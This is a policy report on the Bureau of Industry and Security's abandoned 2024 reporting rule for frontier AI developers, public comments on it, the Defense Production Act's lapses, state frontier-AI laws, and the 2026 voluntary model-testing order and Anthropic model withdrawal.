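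MIRI accepted that the information was sensitive but did not want this to become an excuse for collecting too little. It proposed three tiers of confidentiality. Algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details would get the strictest protection. BIS could share evaluation results with selected agencies and trusted partners, and treat low-risk general information more freely. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) went further in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, suggesting that BIS might become a clearing house, sorting reports and passing on whatever mattered for safety. SIIA and CCIA, by contrast, wanted BIS to hold less data. Section 705 limited disclosure, so BIS would have needed to work out whom it could lawfully share with before trying either MIRI's middle tier or the clearing house.

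### Compute thresholds and open-source models

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* make the clearest case against using computing power as the trigger for reporting. The Center, part of a Washington technology think tank, agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry. But it argued that a model trained with a huge amount of computing power may be harmless, while one trained with less may be dangerous. It wanted BIS to use a model's performance instead, as the AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, had done in draft guidance that July.

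MIRI agreed with much of the diagnosis. It estimated that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and would have nothing to report. Fine-tuning a model, giving it tools, or letting it compute for longer when it answers can also make it much more capable at little cost. OpenAI had just demonstrated the last of these methods with its o1 model. MIRI still wanted to keep the compute threshold because it knew of nothing better.

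A stronger reason to keep the compute threshold, at least as the first trigger, is that BIS wanted notice of training up to six months ahead, when nobody can yet measure the model's performance. A performance test could have been a useful second trigger for finished models that fell below that threshold.

Almost everyone wanted BIS to revise the threshold regularly, but they disagreed on whether it should rise or fall. MIRI expected that it might have to fall as training became more efficient. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, asked for updates at least every six months to keep the rule focused on frontier models, which implies raising the threshold. Encode Justice also suggested revising it twice a year. It also pointed out a flaw in the order's lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data. A model trained on 40% biological data could escape that threshold,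 even if its dataset were twice as large as that of a model with 60% and so contained more biological data. BIS had set those models aside for a separate survey, where the same flaw would have come up.

CCIA and SIIA focused less on the compute threshold than on how to measure training compute. They asked BIS to follow the principles drawn up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. This request is the closest the comments come to the large developers' own views. A common method would have made the reports comparable, but adopting the Forum's would have let the companies BIS was questioning help decide which of their models the rule covered.

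The Center for Data Innovation and Mozilla both said that open-source projects often have no clear owner, so it was uncertain who would answer questions about who owned the weights and how they were protected. The Center feared that the paperwork would drive away volunteers. This seems unlikely for the original training run, because a group of volunteers in 2024 could not have come close to paying for 10^26 operations. Meta, a single company with a large legal staff, trained Llama 3.1 405B and then released the weights. The worry is more realistic for people who modify a large model afterwards, because BIS had not said whether the original training counted toward their total. Mozilla also asked when a project becomes "planned", which is a fair question for companies too, since they consider many training runs that they never carry out.

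### What BIS should have asked

METR found two problems in the red-teaming question. BIS had repeated the order's four subjects for dangerous-capability tests in the preamble but left them out of section 702.7. METR wanted them included there, with a reference to the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance. In the same section, BIS also asked what companies had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better performance means the model is more dangerous. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

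METR also listed specific results that BIS could request, such as scores on Cybench (a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges) and findings from trials comparing people who plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. It expected newer tests to replace these tests.

Chaudhry was less willing to rely on a company's summary of its results. He wrote that companies usually report the average, but that with biological weapons a single rare success may matter more. He wanted BIS to collect raw data, including results that the testers had discarded as anomalies. He also wanted anonymous profiles of the testers, since their reassurance about biological weapons means little if they know no biology or profit from the model's release.

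He also proposed two ways to check companies' reports. One was a confidential channel for workers who thought their employer's report was misleading, and IAPS proposed a similar voluntary channel for staff and third parties. The other was a registry of large clusters of advanced chips. Chip makers would report big sales, data centers would report the chips they held, and cloud companies would verify the identity of large domestic customers. BIS could then compare the registry with developers' reports. Later, features built into the chips might confirm their location and use.

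These proposals would have made the reports more trustworthy but much larger. SIIA had warned that BIS could receive more data than it could usefully process, and Estevez's account of flat budgets and old computers suggests the risk was real. The channel for workers would have cost the least and was perhaps the most valuable idea, because employees often learn of a problem first.

MIRI proposed the longest list of questions and would have added a fifth topic on the location, use and security of computing clusters. It also wanted to know who at each company could order a shutdown and whether anyone had practiced one, citing a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours. MIRI wrote that the information might help to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development". Mace and the attorneys general had accused the administration of wanting that sort of control, and BIS would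 have struggled to defend collecting information for that purpose as a survey of the defense industry.

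## What happened after the order was revoked

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not finished the rule when Biden left office 101 days later. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation confirmed this in *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, written in late January 2025.

BIS could still issue rules in the Biden administration's final weeks. On January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office, it published a large export rule on AI chips and model weights. That was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has dealt with public comments, so BIS had fewer steps to complete. BIS also had less and less reason to finish the reporting rule, because a final version would have arrived just as its main justification disappeared. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), by lawyers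 at Wiley, notes that Trump's side had signaled the revocation for several months.

An agency normally sends a significant rule to the White House budget office for review before publishing it. It is unclear whether BIS ever sent a final version of this one.

### The revocation, the freeze and the review

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, along with many other Biden orders and actions. Two other Biden orders on AI, signed in his last weeks and covering data centers and cybersecurity, were still in force two days later, according to Wiley's lawyers.

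The revocation ended the president's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, along with the interim thresholds. It did not withdraw the BIS proposal, which was a separate agency action. But BIS had designed the proposal around the order, so most of the proposal's explanation now referred to an instruction no longer in effect.

On the same day, Trump froze pending regulations. Federal agencies now needed a review by his appointees before they could propose new rules, finalize rules they had already sent for publication, or act on published rules that had not yet taken effect. The freeze would have stopped the reporting rule even if Trump had left Biden's order in place, because BIS needed the new leadership's approval to publish a final version. Such freezes are routine when the presidency changes hands, and they don't determine what happens to any particular rule.

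In his January 23 order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", Trump told his technology advisers to review what agencies had already done under Biden's order and to suspend or revoke whatever did not "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The BIS proposal clearly fell within that review. The 2024 survey arguably did too, but it was a one-time exercise, so there was little left to suspend.

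Americans for Responsible Innovation said the proposed rule was paused and thought it was unlikely to survive in its current form, because Republicans in Congress had attacked the use of the DPA. New officials would now make the decision. Trump had nominated Howard Lutnick to replace Raimondo as Commerce Secretary, and by May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler held Estevez's old job as head of BIS.

Very little changed for the companies, because the quarterly reporting requirement had never taken effect. No company is known to have kept reporting to BIS after January 2025, and it would be surprising if one had, although section 705's confidentiality rules would probably have kept any such reports from becoming public.

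Some companies have voluntarily let another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their frontier models before release. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had made models available for this testing since 2024. Many other leading developers joined later. The testing covers finished or nearly finished models, whereas BIS had wanted companies to report training runs in advance.

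### The rule's formal status

Federal agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, which appears twice a year. The proposed reporting rule's identification number is 0694-AJ55.

The first regulatory agenda of Trump's second term still included the reporting rule. In September 2025, more than seven months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the agenda's BIS entries, which list the rule under "Final Rule Stage", the label for rules whose next step is a final version.

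The rule's presence on the agenda is weak evidence of intent. It was not among the entries marked as new, so BIS had carried it over from the Biden years, and agencies often leave old projects on the agenda long after anyone has stopped working on them. But officials had clearly looked at some of Biden's AI rules, because the same list contains an entry for rescinding the January 2025 export rule. BIS probably treated the two rules differently because it had already published the export rule as a binding regulation and had to repeal it formally, while the reporting rule was only a proposal that it could ignore.

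BIS is not known to have published a notice withdrawing the proposal, and it is unclear whether later agendas still list it. The proposal is probably best described as dormant. To revive it, BIS would have to write a new justification and update the evidence on how many models exceed the threshold. Asking for comments again would also be safer, since the last ones date from 2024.

### Whether BIS could still send a survey

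BIS conducted the 2024 survey under section 705 of the DPA, not Biden's AI order, and Obama's delegation of DPA powers to the agencies was still in use in August 2026. BIS could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new presidential order, as long as section 705 was in force.

That condition has become less reliable. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four exempt sections: 50 U.S.C. 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565. Section 705, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, is not among them, so it expires with the rest.

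Congress missed the deadline of September 30, 2025, and the DPA lapsed until November. Since then Congress has renewed it three times, each time for less than a year:

| Renewal | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense authorization act, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding act, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The first date comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the last comes from section 2004 of the stopgap act, which the Congressional Record prints in full. The act became law on September 2, 2026, after the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

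The law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new contracts with DPA priority ratings during the 2025 lapse. By the same logic, BIS could not have compelled anyone to answer a new survey. Under the proposed rule, one quarterly notification would have been due on October 15, 2025, in the middle of the lapse, and a company could have argued that it owed BIS nothing that quarter. Unlike a single survey, a standing requirement can't be timed to avoid this problem.

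In early December 2026 the power was again days from expiring. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap funding bill. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected one lasting until February or March. Congress could extend the DPA in the same bill, as it did in September, or fund the government without extending the DPA.

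The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would provide a longer renewal, extending the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, and raise the fine for officials who wrongly disclose that information by the same amount. It would also stop the president from using this power to obtain sensitive personal information, which would hardly affect questions about computing power or model weights. A new subcommittee would study how emerging technologies, possibly including AI, affect national defense. None of these changes would settle the 2024 argument over whether section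 705 covers regular reports on AI models.

### What governments tried instead

Federal and state officials have since adopted several other measures for frontier AI. These measures differ from the BIS proposal, and from each other, in what developers are asked to do.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Who receives it | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, September 2024 | Report training plans, security, ownership of weights and red-team results | BIS | Quarterly | Fines or prison under the DPA; never took effect |
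| Export rule, January 2025 | Get a license for certain exports of chips or model weights | BIS | Before exporting | Binding, but BIS dropped it before the main compliance date |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | The public and the state | Incidents within 15 days | Civil fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | The public and the state | Incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
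| Illinois SB 315 | Meet similar duties and undergo independent audits | The state and outside auditors | Audits yearly from 2028 | Binding |
| Federal order, June 2026 | Give the government access to an unreleased model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | Officially voluntary |

The export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was the strictest of these as written. It revised the controls on advanced chips and, according to Thompson Hine (2025), added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS set the threshold for those models at 10^26 operations, the same as in the reporting proposal. But a company that needs an export license has to wait for a decision before it can proceed, which reporting a model to BIS doesn't require.

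On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. Kessler told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), and the department promised a replacement.

Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* noted that BIS had already missed its own August 2025 target for proposing a replacement. In March 2026, Commerce said on X that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. People who had seen the draft told Reuters that it also looked quite burdensome, as Freifeld (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the draft eight days after its statement. The draft would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That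 Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the BIS proposal in the models it covers. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes. BIS had not settled whether to count these later operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small firm that modifies a very large model would be exempt from most of them.

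California also requires these large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries resemble BIS's quarterly reports, but they cover risks rather than future training runs or computing clusters.

The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reported that New York had opened registration for large developers before its law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law uses the same $500 million revenue limit. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also used 10^26 operations as its main threshold.

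New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than any in the BIS proposal, under which a company might not have described a dangerous incident until BIS next sent it questions. But the deadline starts only once something has gone wrong, so the state gets no warning from it about a risky model in training.

Illinois has gone further in checking what companies report. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). BIS had planned to rely on companies' own answers, and several safety groups had objected to that. Auditors can compare a company's answers with its records, but the reliability of the audits will depend largely on how independent the auditors are of the companies.

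### Voluntary access and the action against Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals directly with unreleased models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the process in section 3. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. A developer may then ask the government whether its unreleased model qualifies as a covered model. If it does, the developer can give the government access before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) gives the limit on this access as 30 days.

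A test of what a model can do is closer to what critics of the compute threshold wanted in 2024. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. But the government gets weeks of notice instead of months, and developers can't easily tell whether their models are covered because the benchmark is classified. Any developer can check a compute threshold by counting operations.

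In section 3(c) Trump ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security pointed out that he had little choice, because he invoked no statute that would let him compel developers. He did not invoke even the DPA, which Biden had used to require only that companies answer questions, a much smaller demand.

Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce showed that it could compel a developer by other means when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

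The legal basis was doubtful. Under the "deemed export" theory, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, BIS had said that potential access was not enough to count as an export. A model's outputs don't exist until a user asks for them. Commerce might have had a firmer basis if it could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of the export rule that BIS had rescinded a year earlier.

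Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered it. There had been no formal testing and no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. The account is hostile, but the lack of an established procedure is hard to dispute. The instruction to create the classified benchmark was only ten days old.

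Section 705 was in force that June, so Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to hand over its test results and explain its safeguards. But such a survey would not have required a withdrawal, and under part 702 Anthropic might have had weeks to answer, so it was unsuitable if officials believed the danger was immediate. With regular reports of the kind BIS proposed, officials might have known more about the model's weaknesses before it was released.

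The voluntary system soon affected other companies. Lawfare reported that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both Lawfare and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concluded that the administration was running a licensing system in practice. After what happened to Anthropic, companies have good reason to agree to such requests, whatever section 3(c) says about licensing.

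The administration reportedly finalized the AI testing framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have kept companies' answers secret, but it had published the thresholds, deadlines and main questions so that anyone could criticize them.
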